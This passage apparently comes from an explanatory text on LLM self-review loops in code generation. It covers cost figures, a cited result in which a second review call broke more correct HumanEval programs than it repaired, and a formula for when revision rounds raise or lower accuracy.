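With 5,000 hidden reasoning tokens per call, the first figure would rise to $4.75. Prices don't affect the second row, because the loop breaks more candidates than it repairs. When the generator is already good, reducing false alarms from 10% to 2% helps more than raising the catch rate from 30% to 80%.

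*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) reports a result similar to the second row. A model solved 95.1% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, then reviewed and rewrote its own programs in a second call. The second call repaired 4 programs and broke 51, which lowered accuracy to 66.5%. Another version skipped the second call when the model was confident in its answer. It was confident on 163 of the 164 problems, and accuracy stayed at 95.1%.

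Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's analysis shows where this reversal occurs. If a round corrects a wrong candidate with probability g and makes a right one wrong with probability h, accuracy rises only while p is below g / (g + h). In the first two rows, g is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and h is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the limit is 88%.

An outside test of the revision raises that limit. Suppose the program replaces a candidate only if its revision passes the test, and the test accepts 90% of the revisions that repair an error. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's condition, the loop in the second row would improve accuracy as long as the test accepted fewer than about 36% of the revisions that break a correct candidate.
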